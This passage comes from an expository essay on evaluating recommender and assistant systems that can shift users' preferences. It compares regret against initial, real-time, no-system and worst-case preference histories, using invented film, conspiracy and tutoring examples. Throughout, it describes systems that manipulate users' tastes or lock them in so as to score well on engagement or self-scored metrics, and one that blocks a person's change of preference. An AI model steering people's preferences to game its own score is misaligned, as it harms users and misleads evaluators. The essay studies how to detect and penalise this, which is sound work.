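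A system may also try to prevent the person's preferences from changing. In the Overcooked game, suppose the human player at first cares only about the score and delivering plates. In a far corner of the kitchen, they notice that they could carry an onion back to a pot with almost no extra effort, which would raise the score. But delivering the onion would make them like onions more, and they would then want to handle fewer of the plates. A robot that maximises the initial reward therefore has a reason to block them from picking up the onion.

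### Faults in the first record

The examples so far assume that the evaluator measured the initial preferences correctly. No published study appears to have tested a record of initial preferences on a preference learner, so the remedies below rest on reasoning and invented numbers.

First answers are often hasty, and their errors don't average out over the evenings, because the evaluator uses the same record every time. Suppose a viewer's true utilities are 0.6 for a comedy and 0.4 for a drama, and each recorded number is equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. An assistant that correctly shows comedies should have no regret. But a quarter of the time, the recorded utilities are 0.4 for the comedy and 0.6 for the drama, and the assistant gets a regret of 2.0 for showing ten comedies.

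The evaluator can ask every question twice and average the answers. If the errors are independent, the averaged answers rank the two films wrongly only one time in sixteen. This doubles the number of questions, and some people will give up, as some participants in the transplant study did. People may also remember and repeat their first answers, in which case the errors aren't independent and asking again adds little.

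Asking on different days helps correct for moods. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods for learning rewards also pick up passing appetites, emotions and mistaken beliefs. In the example of Diana and her AI trainer, the best policy is never to nudge her if the evaluator records her preferences while she is tired on the couch, and to nudge her every time if the evaluator records them after a workout. Averaging the two sets of preferences wouldn't settle which one the trainer should follow.

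People also can't say much about options they have never tried. If a viewer has never seen a silent film, the evaluator can leave silent films unscored by skipping the evenings when the assistant shows one and excluding silent films when working out the best film available on other evenings. An assistant could exploit this by showing only silent films and accumulating no regret, so the evaluator should report what share of the evenings the score covers.

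Alternatively, the evaluator can give regret as a range. If all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and the viewer's favourite known film is worth 1.0, the regret for one silent film could be anywhere from 0 to 1.0. Four silent films widen the range of the total by 4.0, which may make it too wide to distinguish a good assistant from a bad one. Letting the viewer try a silent film before the record begins would narrow the range, but the trial might change their taste.

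The hardest fault to repair is that an earlier system may have shaped the starting preferences. In the conspiracy example, suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the evaluator records his preferences. The best policy under those preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy content and, if he returns to his natural state, to influence him into becoming a conspiracy theorist again.

An evaluator could ask people to go without recommendations for a month before recording their preferences. Many would refuse, and those who agreed might be unusual. A month may also be too short for tastes to recover, if they recover at all. The evaluator could instead use ratings from before the earlier system, although these may be sparse or come from a shared account. With either method, something will already have influenced the recorded preferences, so the evaluator can claim at most that the system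 under test didn't cause them.

### Recording again at set dates

People learn, so their first answers go out of date. An evaluator could repeat the questionnaire every few months and judge each choice by the latest answers, which would let the literature student's new taste count. But the system acts on the person between questionnaires, so the new answers can reflect its influence.

Suppose the assistant shows ten thrillers to the viewer who loves documentaries. After the third evening, the viewer comes to prefer thrillers, valuing them at 1.0 and documentaries at 0.3.

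| When the evaluator records preferences | Regret |
|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 7.0 |
| At the start and again after the fifth evening | 3.5 |
| At the start and again after every evening | 2.1 |
| At the end, applied to all ten evenings | 0 |

If the evaluator records preferences more often, the score gets closer to real-time regret, and a conversion starts to improve the system's score sooner. Scoring the whole run against a single new record brings back the original problem, even if the system had no part in collecting that record.

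Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about retraining a system at intervals on fresh preferences. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he may tell the evaluator that he wants to stay one. They also analyze a system that chooses each action as though the person's present preferences would last. This helps Derek, because the assistant stops encouraging him as soon as he dislikes being a poet. It doesn't help Bob if he starts out influenced, because the system keeps giving him what he now wants.

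A system that minimises its regret against only the current questionnaire doesn't plan to influence the answers to the next one. A system that minimises its total regret across several questionnaires may do so, because changing someone's preferences just before a recording date adds little regret under the old answers and improves every later score. Keeping the dates secret makes the timing harder to exploit, but a lasting change in preferences still improves the scores after the next recording, whenever it happens.

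The evaluator can keep the preferences recorded at the start and report regret separately against those and the later ones. If the two scores differ, someone has to find out why the person's preferences changed, for example by comparing that person with people who didn't have the system.

### Earlier and later selves

Bricker (1980) observes in *Prudence* that a person's ideas of what is good at different times may conflict radically. Scoring against the initial record gives the earlier idea authority over the later one, and the evaluator needs a reason for this other than that the earlier idea came first.

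Parfit's present-aim theory offers one possible reason to score against the preferences recorded at the start. As Carroll and colleagues summarise it, a person's present aims should guide what they do, with no special weight for the aims they will have later. They consider this broadly equivalent to using the initial reward. The equivalence is closest on the day the person decides to use the system. A year later, their aims may have changed, and the theory would then seem to favour the new aims over the recorded ones.

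A stronger argument is that a system can cause the approval it later receives. In a paper on nudges, which are attempts to steer people's decisions without forcing them, Pettigrew discusses a worry raised by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein. A nudge can be judged by whether people approve of it afterwards, but some nudges lead to experiences that change what people value, and then people may approve only because the nudge changed them. Preferences recorded at the start avoid this problem because the person gave them before the system did anything.

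*Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes a case where later approval is sincere but still looks like a poor guide. Deborah wants a baby but has a virus, and if she conceives now, the child will probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk, and she currently much prefers to wait. But if she conceives now, she will most likely love that child so much that she wouldn't exchange them for the healthy one she could have had. She can predict this today, but it hardly seems a reason to conceive now.

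Other examples in the book count against relying on earlier preferences. Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she has completely lost that desire and is now committed to studying particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place to study physics. An assistant scored against preferences recorded when she wanted to be a musician would push her towards the band, to satisfy a desire she no longer has. Pettigrew relates her case to Parfit's original example, in which someone who always wanted to be a poet changes their mind.

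Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, gives a principle that would explain why Derek's ambition shouldn't settle the matter. When our actions will shape our preferences, only how we feel about a life while we are leading it counts. On this view, Derek's misery as a poet matters more than the enthusiasm he had before he tried being one.

Used as a scoring rule, however, Bykvist's principle again rewards a system for steering people's preferences. Only the opinion of the person living the life counts, so a system can score well by making people content with whatever it gives them. Carroll and colleagues object that the approach requires trusting the judgement of future selves, which is doubtful when something may have unduly influenced them, as with Bob, who is perfectly happy as a conspiracy theorist.

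Later preferences may not give a consistent answer. Bykvist's example is someone who will prefer being unmarried if they marry, and being married if they don't. Pettigrew describes a novelist called Cheragh, whose literary standards will rise if she writes her book. The book would meet her present standards but not her new ones, so she will regret writing it. If she doesn't write it, her standards won't change and she will wish she had. By her initial preferences, she should write the book. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes the difficulty as finding a stable standard of well-being when unstable preferences set it. The initial record is stable because the evaluator stopped measuring, which is convenient but doesn't give the first preferences any special authority.

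Pettigrew favours neither side outright. He treats himself as a collective of selves with different values, and his decisions as something like group decisions in which each self has a weight. For an evaluator, the dispute then becomes how to set the weights. Carroll and colleagues add that even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans if a person reassesses them at every decision.

### When an evaluator can defend this reference

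Scoring against the initial record is easiest to defend when the evaluator wants to know whether a system did what people wanted when they agreed to use it. Choosing films for ten evenings is a good example, because the options are mostly familiar, people have little time for a considered change of taste, and holding them to last week's preferences does little harm. The evaluator should also have asked people about their preferences at least twice and found the answers reasonably stable.

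Scoring against the recorded preferences is also defensible when people ask to be held to what they said. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Someone struggling with temptation may want this kind of help, and an evaluator who scored the assistant by Alice's latest request would penalise it for helping. But she may have sincerely changed her mind, so the evaluator needs to know whether she meant her first instruction to apply even then, and for how long.

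A record of starting preferences is a poor choice for tutors and therapy chatbots, where people may be paying mainly to be influenced. Here the evaluator can also ask people at the start how they would like to change. In Pettigrew's example, Giang values seriousness in everything and regards joking with friends as a waste of time, but he would like to value seriousness slightly less and frivolity a little more. A companion who made him laugh would be penalised if scored against his tastes, but not if scored against his wishes about those tastes. Similarly, the literature student might have said at the start that they hoped to learn to enjoy difficult books.

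The notation Carroll and colleagues use can't express such wishes directly, so they suggest extending it to let a reward function evaluate the change from one set of preferences to another. In practice, the wording of the wish matters more than the notation. An evaluator can check whether "I'd like to enjoy difficult novels by the summer" came true, but "I'd like better taste" would let a system justify almost any change by citing the changed person's approval.

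## Scoring against a model of the user without the system

An evaluator can avoid some lock-in by letting the reference utility change in the way the person would have changed without the system. Write bₜ(a) for the utility of option a under the preferences the person would have held on evening t if a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, had taken the system's place. Then

regret against no-system preferences = sum over all evenings of [ max bₜ − bₜ(aₜ) ]

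where max bₜ is the highest such utility among the films available that evening.

Suppose two viewers at first value documentaries at 1.0 and thrillers at 0.3, and both reverse those values after the fifth evening. The assistant shows each viewer five documentaries and then five thrillers. The first viewer changed because of a friend and would have done so without the assistant. The second changed only because the assistant played a trailer for a thriller before every documentary.

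| Reference utility | Viewer changed by a friend | Viewer changed by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Preferences held each evening | 0 | 0 |
| Final preferences | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| No-system preferences | 0 | 3.5 |

Only the preferences a viewer would have without the system distinguish the two cases. The assistant can't lower this score by changing a viewer's taste, because bₜ doesn't depend on anything the assistant did. But nobody can observe bₜ for a person who used the assistant.

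### The reward that would have been learnt

Armstrong and colleagues give a general recipe for such a reference and illustrate it with an envelope. If people tell an agent to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, the agent can't affect what was written. If they tell it to maximise the reward that will be in the envelope in an hour, the agent can write that reward itself. They could instead tell it to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can still put its own message in the envelope, but that message contains no information about what would otherwise have been there.

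The recipe starts from any learning process, including a riggable one, and a fixed baseline policy. In each possible environment, the baseline policy would produce certain histories with certain probabilities. The learning process assigns probabilities to reward functions after each history. Averaging over the histories gives

P(R | environment) = Σ P(h | baseline policy, environment) × P(R | h)

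The agent's own policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the resulting process is uninfluenceable.

This makes the choice of baseline policy very important. In the parent-advice gridworld, the mother's answer counted as correct because the baseline was to walk straight to her. If the baseline had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been correct instead. If it had been to ask nobody, the two careers would have stayed at even odds in every environment, and taking the money would have been the best policy even when both parents would have said doctor.

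The last case shows a problem with using "doing nothing" as the baseline for a film assistant. An assistant that does nothing collects no ratings, so the evaluator needs another source of evidence about what the viewer would have wanted.

### Estimating one user's preferences without the system

A randomly chosen group without the system, as in the earlier comparison test, shows how preferences would have changed on average, but an average can be a poor reference for an individual. If half the group values documentaries at 1.0 and thrillers at 0.3, and the other half the reverse, the average is 0.65 for both, and neither recommendation has any regret when scored against it.

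In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to estimate these preferences for each user from the lists of items that users saw and the items they picked, which recommenders already record.

The method begins with a choice model, an assumption about how preferences produce choices. It is a version of the logit rule:

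P(user picks item x) is proportional to (share of x in the list) × e^(β × value of x)

As before, β is the user's decisiveness. The experiments represent a user's preferences and an item's features as directions on a circle. The item's value is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so it is 1 if they match, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

The researchers then train a neural network on the records. The network takes the lists and choices so far and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The choice model converts this distribution into probabilities for the next pick, and training adjusts the network until those probabilities fit what users picked. The network never receives users' actual preferences, so it has to infer how they change.

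The researchers use the network to simulate how a user would respond to a different recommender. They sample a list from the new recommender, sample the user's pick from the network's predicted probabilities, add both to the user's record and predict again. They run this simulation many times and average over the resulting histories.

The recommender has already influenced the user, so simulating forward from today isn't enough to show what the user's preferences would be without it. Another network therefore estimates the user's initial preferences from their later choices. The simulation restarts from that estimate, with a random recommender in place of the one the user had. Carroll and colleagues call the resulting preferences natural preference shifts.

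Their ideal baseline was how preferences would change if the user could access and take in all content, rather than a recommender's small, biased selection. Nobody can collect data from such a user, so they settled for random lists, which at least remove the recommender's control over what appears.

### A simulation with known preferences

To check the method, the researchers needed to know users' true preferences, so they tested it on simulated users. They generated 10,000 ten-step histories and used 7,500 to train the networks and 2,500 to validate them.

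The simulated users expect future lists to resemble the most common items in the current one, and they tend to adopt preferences that such lists would satisfy. A recommender can therefore shift their preferences by showing a narrow range of items.

The researchers also gave recommenders a reason to do so. Users start with preferences around 130 degrees on the circle. Decisiveness has a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a peak of 4 at 270 degrees, the same values as in the earlier logit example. More decisive users more reliably pick the items they value most, so a recommender earns more engagement from users near 270 degrees. With random lists, most users drift towards 80 degrees instead.

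The comparison included short-horizon recommenders, which maximise engagement at the next step, and long-horizon recommenders, which maximise total engagement. The training objective for the penalised versions was an equally weighted sum of engagement, the value of the chosen items under the user's initial preferences, and their value under the no-system preferences.

| Value of the chosen items by | Short horizon | Long horizon | Short horizon, penalised | Long horizon, penalised |
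|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences then held (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| No-system preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Published total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

An evaluator who looked only at engagement would choose the unpenalized long-horizon recommender. It scores lowest against both of the other references, because it drives users towards 270 degrees and then gives them what they have come to want. The short-horizon recommender pushes users the same way, but less strongly.

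These figures are values, so higher is better. To convert them to regrets, the evaluator needs the best possible total. The catalogue covers the whole circle, so the best item is always worth 1. If the scored histories have ten steps, like the training histories, the best total is 10 and

regret = 10 − value

The long-horizon recommender has a regret of 2.51 measured against the preferences users hold at each step, 10.08 against their initial preferences and 11.09 against their no-system preferences. The penalised version has regrets of 4.72, 3.79 and 5.43, in the same order. A regret above 10 means the items users picked were, on average, slightly opposed to what they would have wanted.

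No recommender could reach 10, because users choose imperfectly from mixed lists. An evaluator could instead subtract each recommender's total from the best attainable total. This wouldn't change the ranking under the initial or no-system preferences, because the best attainable total is then the same for every recommender. But under the preferences users hold at the time, the best attainable total depends on which preferences each recommender has produced, so the ranking could change.

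The researchers trained the penalised recommenders on the same three measures that make up the total, so the high totals are weaker evidence than they look. The results do show that training can reduce unwanted shifts, at some loss of engagement, in a world whose rules are known. Comparing the two unpenalised recommenders reveals more about the measures, because neither was trained on the initial or no-system preferences.

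### Errors in the learned model

The figures above use the simulated users' true preferences. With real people, an evaluator would have only the learned model's estimates. Carroll and colleagues therefore scored the long-horizon recommenders both ways. They also trained others entirely inside the learned model, as a company might to avoid experimenting on its users.

| Long-horizon recommender | True total | Estimated total |
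|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained with the simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| No penalty, trained inside the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained with the simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Penalty, trained inside the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model correctly ranks both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, although it reverses the order of the two penalised ones. The paper treats this ranking as initial evidence that estimates could guide the choice of a recommender. But the model overrates both unpenalised recommenders, which steer most, and underrates both penalised ones, so the true gap of 9.72 between the first and third rows shrinks to 5.96.

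The model's error is largest for the first recommender, where it matters most. That recommender's value was −1.09 by the true no-system preferences, but the model estimated it at 2.05. An evaluator who rejected any recommender with a negative value would therefore have approved it. Its regret would have appeared as 7.95 instead of 11.09.

The model overrates the unpenalised recommender trained inside it by 3.81, compared with 2.58 for the one trained with the simulated users. This may be because training finds behaviour that the model wrongly predicts will do well. Two recommenders are too few to establish this, but the possibility is a good reason not to use the same model for training and the final evaluation.

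A wrong choice model is another source of error. When the researchers used one with the wrong levels of decisiveness, the network still predicted preferences nearly as well as exact inference with the true rules. Larger mistakes in the choice model led to worse results. In their tests, they also led to worse predictions of held-out choices, so an evaluator could compare several candidate models by how well they predict those choices.

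That check has limits, because different preferences can produce the same choices. The simulation removes one ambiguity by fixing the length of every preference vector at 1, which prevents a user from caring more or less about everything. Real users can vary in this way, which makes it hard again to tell stronger preferences from greater decisiveness. By the earlier bound, errors of up to δ in the model's estimates of bₜ can shift each evening's regret by up to 2δ.

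The training records may also be a problem. In the simulation, half of the training histories came from a recommender very close to the random baseline, since it showed the full range of content 80 percent of the time. A commercial platform's records come mostly from recommenders built to hold people's attention. If no user has seen random lists, the model has to extrapolate how people would respond to them. Even in the simulation, estimates of the path a user would have taken under another recommender were somewhat worse than the other predictions.

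An evaluator can test the guess by giving a small, randomly chosen group the baseline from the start and checking whether the model predicts their choices. Independent questionnaires for the same group would also test the model's estimates of their preferences. If the model fails for these people, who did not have the system, there is little reason to trust it for everyone else.

### What counts as the system's absence

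The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues includes this reference among its possible objectives, as the natural-shifts reward:

natural-shifts reward = sum over t of Σ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(aₜ; θ)

where the inner sum runs over all the preferences θ that the person might hold. It weights each by its probability at that moment if the system had always taken an action that does nothing.

Scoring against a model of the user without the system corrects one fault of using a fixed record. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system arrives. By his initial preferences, showing him conspiracy content in all ten rounds produces no regret. But if the system did nothing, he would return to his natural state after one round, so this method scores every round from the second onwards by his natural preferences. Showing him the content in those rounds adds 110 to the regret each time,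 or 990 in total.

This objective has other faults. Derek would go on wanting to be a poet if his assistant did nothing, so an assistant scored this way would still push him into a life he will dislike. In the clickbait example, a user who never saw clickbait would never become disillusioned with it. That user's preferences therefore always favour clickbait, even after the real user has had enough of it.

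"Doing nothing" is also only one way to interpret the system's absence. A person without a film assistant might ask friends, read reviews, watch whatever is on television or use a rival service. Random recommendations don't closely resemble any of these. They might bore some viewers and introduce others to films they would never have found.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. In the opening example, the viewer whom the assistant changed with trailers had a regret of 3.5. If the baseline is a rival service that plays the same trailers, the viewer would have changed anyway, and the regret falls to 0. A company could excuse its steering by choosing a baseline that steers people in the same direction. Choosing the previous version of its product would have a similar effect, because the score would cover only what the new version added.

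An evaluator can reduce this risk by naming the baseline before seeing any results and by reporting regret under more than one baseline. When deciding whether to release the product at all, the most relevant baseline is what users would do without it. A rival product that also steers people is a poor baseline for measuring how much this one steers them.

Other people complicate matters further. Maniu, Ioannidis and Cautis (2020), in *Bandits Under the Influence*, model users whose tastes move towards those of their friends:

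taste now = α × own inherent taste + (1 − α) × weighted average of friends' previous tastes

This formula doesn't include recommendations, so users' tastes change in the same way whatever the recommender does. The preferences they hold at each moment are therefore the ones they would hold without the system, and regret measured against them is a fair score even though they keep changing. Maniu and colleagues adapted two standard bandit algorithms to this setting without increasing the rate at which the algorithms' regret grows over time.

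They list as a limitation that the model leaves out how recommendations affect taste. If a recommender can change a viewer's tastes, and through that viewer their friends' tastes, an evaluator would have to estimate what the whole group's tastes would be without the recommender.

### Policy regret

Another line of research changes the comparison instead of the reference utility. Standard regret compares the system's choice in each round with a different choice, keeping everything before that round unchanged, and sums the differences over all rounds. This comparison makes little sense if the user reacts to the system's choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the benchmark is then an impossible situation, in which the user reacts to one sequence of actions while the system plays another.

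They propose policy regret, which compares whole histories. Write vₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) for the value of evening t, given every film up to that point. If the alternative is to show the same kind of film y every evening, then

standard regret = max over y of Σ [ vₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, y) − vₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) ]

policy regret = max over y of Σ vₜ(y, …, y) − Σ vₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

In the second formula, the viewer has seen only y since the first evening and has reacted accordingly. If the viewer's reactions never depend on earlier films, the two formulas give the same result.

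Suppose a documentary is worth 1.0 to a viewer and a thriller 0.3, but a thriller leaves the viewer so irritated that any film the next evening is worth 0. An assistant that shows a thriller on each of ten evenings delivers a total value of 0.3. Its standard regret is only 0.7, all from the first evening, because after that a documentary would have been worthless too. Arora and colleagues describe getting low regret this way as "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". The assistant's policy regret, which compares this viewer with one who saw ten documentaries, is 10 − 0.3 = 9.7.

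Policy regret is a more sensible measure here, but no algorithm can keep it low for every possible user. The proof uses a user who never forgives a bad first choice. Every system must start with some action, perhaps at random. Suppose the system chooses a particular action first with probability p, and that this choice makes every later round worth 0, while any other first choice makes every later round worth 1. The expected policy regret over T rounds then grows in proportion to pT, and nothing the system does later can reduce it. Standard regret is zero, since no later action makes any difference.

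They therefore limit the user's memory. If reactions depend only on the last m actions, an algorithm can repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds, then learn from the block's average result. Actions from earlier blocks affect only the first few rounds of each block. With a fixed number of actions, policy regret over T rounds then grows at most in proportion to T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, the bound is 100 after 1,000 rounds and 10,000 after a million, so the average per round falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

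Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) report in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* that later work proved a matching lower bound, so in general no algorithm can improve on the T^(2/3) rate. But the guarantee requires a user who eventually forgets, so it doesn't cover steering that permanently changes a viewer's taste, which is the kind an evaluator would worry about most.

The 2018 paper also shows that the two kinds of regret can conflict. In one example, repeating the same action earns 0.5 per round. Switching after two identical actions earns 1, but any action earns 0 when the previous two differ. The best long-run plan is never to switch, which earns about 50 over 100 rounds. Its standard regret is also about 50, because in almost every round a switch would have earned 0.5 more. The only way to keep standard regret low is to earn almost nothing. So "low regret" could describe either the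 best plan or a very bad one, depending on which kind of regret is meant.

Policy regret is still circular if each history is scored by the preferences it produces. In the conspiracy example, ten rounds of influence are worth 800 by the preferences Bob holds at each moment, and leaving him alone is worth 100. Leaving him alone therefore has a policy regret of 700, while turning him into a conspiracy theorist has none. Real-time regret has its own faults, but it was lower for leaving him alone.

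To fix this, an evaluator can compare whole histories but judge them all by the same no-system preferences. Bob would then value ten rounds of influence at −1,000 and being left alone at 100, so influencing him has a regret of 1,100. When the system chooses every film itself, this regret equals the one at the start of this section. The two differ when viewers choose from a list, because another policy might have led them to choose differently.

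### Benchmarks that a recommender can reach

When users choose for themselves, some alternatives are impossible for any recommender to achieve. *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences* (Agarwal and Brown, 2022) studies a recommender that offers a menu of several items in each round. The user picks one, with probabilities that depend on each item's share of their past picks. Regret is measured in the recommender's reward for each pick, such as advertising revenue, and not in the user's satisfaction.

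They prove that no algorithm can make its average regret approach zero against the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if the recommender knows exactly how the user's preferences change. In one of their constructions, doing well later requires an irreversible early commitment. They also rule out a benchmark based on the best mix of picks for a user with a perfectly balanced history, because pursuing that mix can move the user to a state where good rewards are no longer available.

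They solve this by comparing the recommender only with mixes of picks that some choice of menus could produce regardless of the user's history. Suppose an assistant offers two kinds of film at a time, and a viewer is twice as likely to pick a documentary as the other kind offered. If every menu includes a documentary, the viewer picks one two-thirds of the time, so a target of 60 percent documentaries is possible.

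After a run of thrillers, the viewer might be twice as likely to pick a thriller as anything else, and indifferent between documentaries and comedies. Documentaries then can't exceed 50 percent, even if they always appear beside a comedy. The benchmark excludes the 60 percent target because the recommender can't always reach it. If these are the only two possible states, the benchmark still includes a mix of 40 percent documentaries, 30 percent comedies and 30 percent thrillers, since suitable menus can produce it in both.

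Agarwal and Brown give an algorithm whose regret against this benchmark grows roughly as T^(3/4). It requires that every item keep some minimum chance of being picked, and that the recommender can predict the user's behaviour from a small range of histories. If that minimum chance is high enough, the benchmark also includes close approximations to all sufficiently varied mixes. This gives a recommender a reason to keep its menus diverse, since extreme habits can be hard to reverse.

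The benchmark is useful to an evaluator because it depends on the user's possible reactions, not on the history that the recommender happened to produce, so driving someone towards thrillers doesn't make the comparison easier. But the score would show how well the recommender served the user only if the rewards came from the user's preferences without the system instead of from advertising revenue. Estimating the reactions can also harm the user, because the algorithm learns them by deliberately moving the user's history to several different points.

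Agarwal and Brown (2024), in *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences*, study a user whose memory fades, so older picks count for less. If preferences also grow with familiarity in a suitably regular way, a recommender can compete with nearly every mix of items. They also prove a hardness result for general preferences, which they take as strong evidence that going far beyond the narrower benchmark requires extra assumptions of this kind.

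A wider benchmark is not always better for the user, because low regret against it may require steering. Any mix outside the narrower benchmark is impossible to produce for at least some histories. If the user has such a history, the recommender can match the mix only by first changing what the user tends to pick.

### No credit for improving on the person's own path

Scoring against a model of the user without the system avoids lock-in only to the extent that the user would have changed anyway. In the earlier example, a tutor assigned three adventure stories and then seven modern novels to a student who started out preferring adventure stories. Under this scoring, the tutor's regret depends on when the student would have come to prefer novels without help.

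| Student's path without the tutor | Tutor's regret |
|---|---|
| Prefers novels after the third assignment | 0 |
| Prefers novels after the sixth assignment | 2.4 |
| Never comes to prefer novels | 5.6 |

The tutor gets its worst score with the student who needed it most, and Diana's trainer has the same problem. If the trainer did nothing, Diana would stay tired on the couch. Judged by her preferences in that state, each nudge has a regret of 110, no matter how grateful she would be once energised.

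The way a person would develop without the system may also be bad. Suppose Bob's friends would have turned him into a conspiracy theorist, and the system's influence prevents this. The reference is then the conspiracy theorist's preferences, under which leaving Bob alone scores 200 less per round than showing him the content. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in their 2024 paper that nothing guarantees that people's natural development is ideal, and that using this objective means giving up on improving it.

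They also consider a stricter rule. A system must leave the person's preferences on exactly the path they would have taken without it, and may then satisfy the preferences held at each moment. This prevents all steering, but in most of their examples the only policy left is to do nothing, and a tutor or therapy chatbot that followed the rule would be of little use.

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest using the comparison more modestly, by treating a large departure from the no-system path as a reason to investigate. They accept that some of the recommenders this flags will be harmless. For the film assistant, the investigation could start by asking viewers whether they knew about the trailers and whether they mind.

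## Computing regret under several possible preference histories

Regret against the initial record and regret against no-system preferences can rank the same systems differently. An evaluator who can't justify relying on either one can compute regret under several preference histories, then take the worst result or the average. This approach comes from preference elicitation, where a system often has to recommend something before it knows the person's utility function.

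### Minimax regret

Wang and Boutilier, in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, adopted a rule for this situation. Let U be the set of utility functions that fit the person's answers so far. The worst-case regret of option a is

worst-case regret of a = max over u in U of [ max u − u(a) ]

and the system recommends the option with the smallest worst-case regret. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes this as allowing an adversary to choose the person's utility function from U.

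Suppose a film viewer's answers leave two possibilities. Either the viewer values thrillers at 1.0, comedies at 0.6 and documentaries at 0.3, or the values for thrillers and documentaries are swapped.

| Recommendation | Regret if thrillers are the favourite | Regret if documentaries are the favourite | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Comedy | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Documentary | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

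Minimax regret selects the comedy, which is not the best choice under any of the candidate utility functions but limits regret to 0.4. If the viewer then says they would rather watch a thriller than a documentary, only one utility function remains, and the thriller has a worst-case regret of 0.

With many options, a system can't list the possibilities like this. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) splits the calculation into stages. It first finds the most a person could lose by getting one option instead of a particular alternative. It then takes the largest of these losses for each option and picks the option for which that loss is smallest.

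The system can keep asking questions until the smallest worst-case regret falls below a chosen threshold. *RIGA* (2023) notes that if this regret reaches zero, the recommended option is certain to be optimal by the person's own preferences. That guarantee covers only the options on offer, as do the other regret bounds that Zilberstein and colleagues discuss. In *Constraint-Based Optimization and Utility Elicitation Using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues tested several ways of choosing questions and found that some needed few questions and ran fast enough for live use.

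A cautious system could maximise worst-case utility instead of minimising worst-case regret. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) study both rules in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, partly to help agencies choose policies for allocating housing to homeless people. The rules can lead to different choices. Suppose a viewer in a good mood values a thriller at 1.0 and a comedy at 0.5, but in a bad mood values them at 0.2 and 0.3. The comedy has the better worst-case utility, 0.3 against 0.2, but the thriller has the better worst-case regret, 0.1 against 0.5. Maximising worst-case utility therefore bases the choice on the viewer's bad mood, when the choice of film hardly matters. Vayanos and colleagues also found that switching between the rules changes which questions are best to ask.

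The basic method can remove the true utility function from U after one careless answer. In *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015) point out that the minimax methods they reviewed can't handle inaccurate or contradictory answers. Vayanos and colleagues deal with this by allowing a limited amount of error.

When tastes change, contradictory answers may both be correct. If a viewer prefers thrillers to documentaries on the first evening and documentaries to thrillers on the tenth, no single utility function fits both answers, so U is empty. A preference history can fit both, because each answer applies only to the evening the viewer gave it.

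### From utility functions to histories

Let Q be a set of preference histories, and let qₜ(a) be the utility of option a in round t under history q. If a system chose a₁, a₂ and so on, then

regret under q = sum over all rounds of [ max qₜ − qₜ(aₜ) ]

worst-case regret = max over q in Q of regret under q

average regret = sum over q in Q of w(q) × regret under q

where the weights w(q) add up to one. The system's choices stay the same throughout, and only the preferences used to score them change.

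Extending the method in this way weakens its guarantee. In ordinary elicitation, only one candidate utility function is the person's, so more questions can eventually identify it. But an evaluator could measure someone's preferences perfectly before and after steering and still find that they conflict. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every utility function that the person could come to hold. The ambiguity remains even though their 2024 paper assumes full knowledge of those functions and of how they change. A worst-case regret of zero is then usually impossible, so the evaluator has to compare systems that each do badly under some history.

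### Three systems and three histories

In this invented example, three systems each choose among options A, B and C for ten rounds. Their users start with the same preferences.

| Preferences | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| From round 5, without any system | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| After steering by System 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

System 1 shows C once, A three times and then B six times, and its user's preferences develop as they would have without it. System 2 always shows C and steers its user into preferring C. System 3 always shows A and keeps its user's preferences as they were at the start. All three systems correctly infer their users' final preferences.

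| Reference utility | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final inferred utility (self-scored) | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Initial preferences throughout | 24 | 60 | 0 |
| No-system history | 6 | 60 | 18 |
| Steered preferences throughout | 54 | 0 | 60 |

For example, under the initial preferences System 1 loses 6 by showing C in the first round and 3 in each of the six rounds when it shows B, for a total of 24. Under the no-system history, B is the right choice from round 5 onwards, so its only loss is the 6 from the first round.

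Self-scored regret puts System 1 last, although it is the only system that didn't influence its user. Combining the other rows gives these results, with equal weights for the averages:

| Histories in the set | Rule | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial and no-system | Worst case | 24 | 60 | 18 |
| Initial and no-system | Average | 15 | 60 | 9 |
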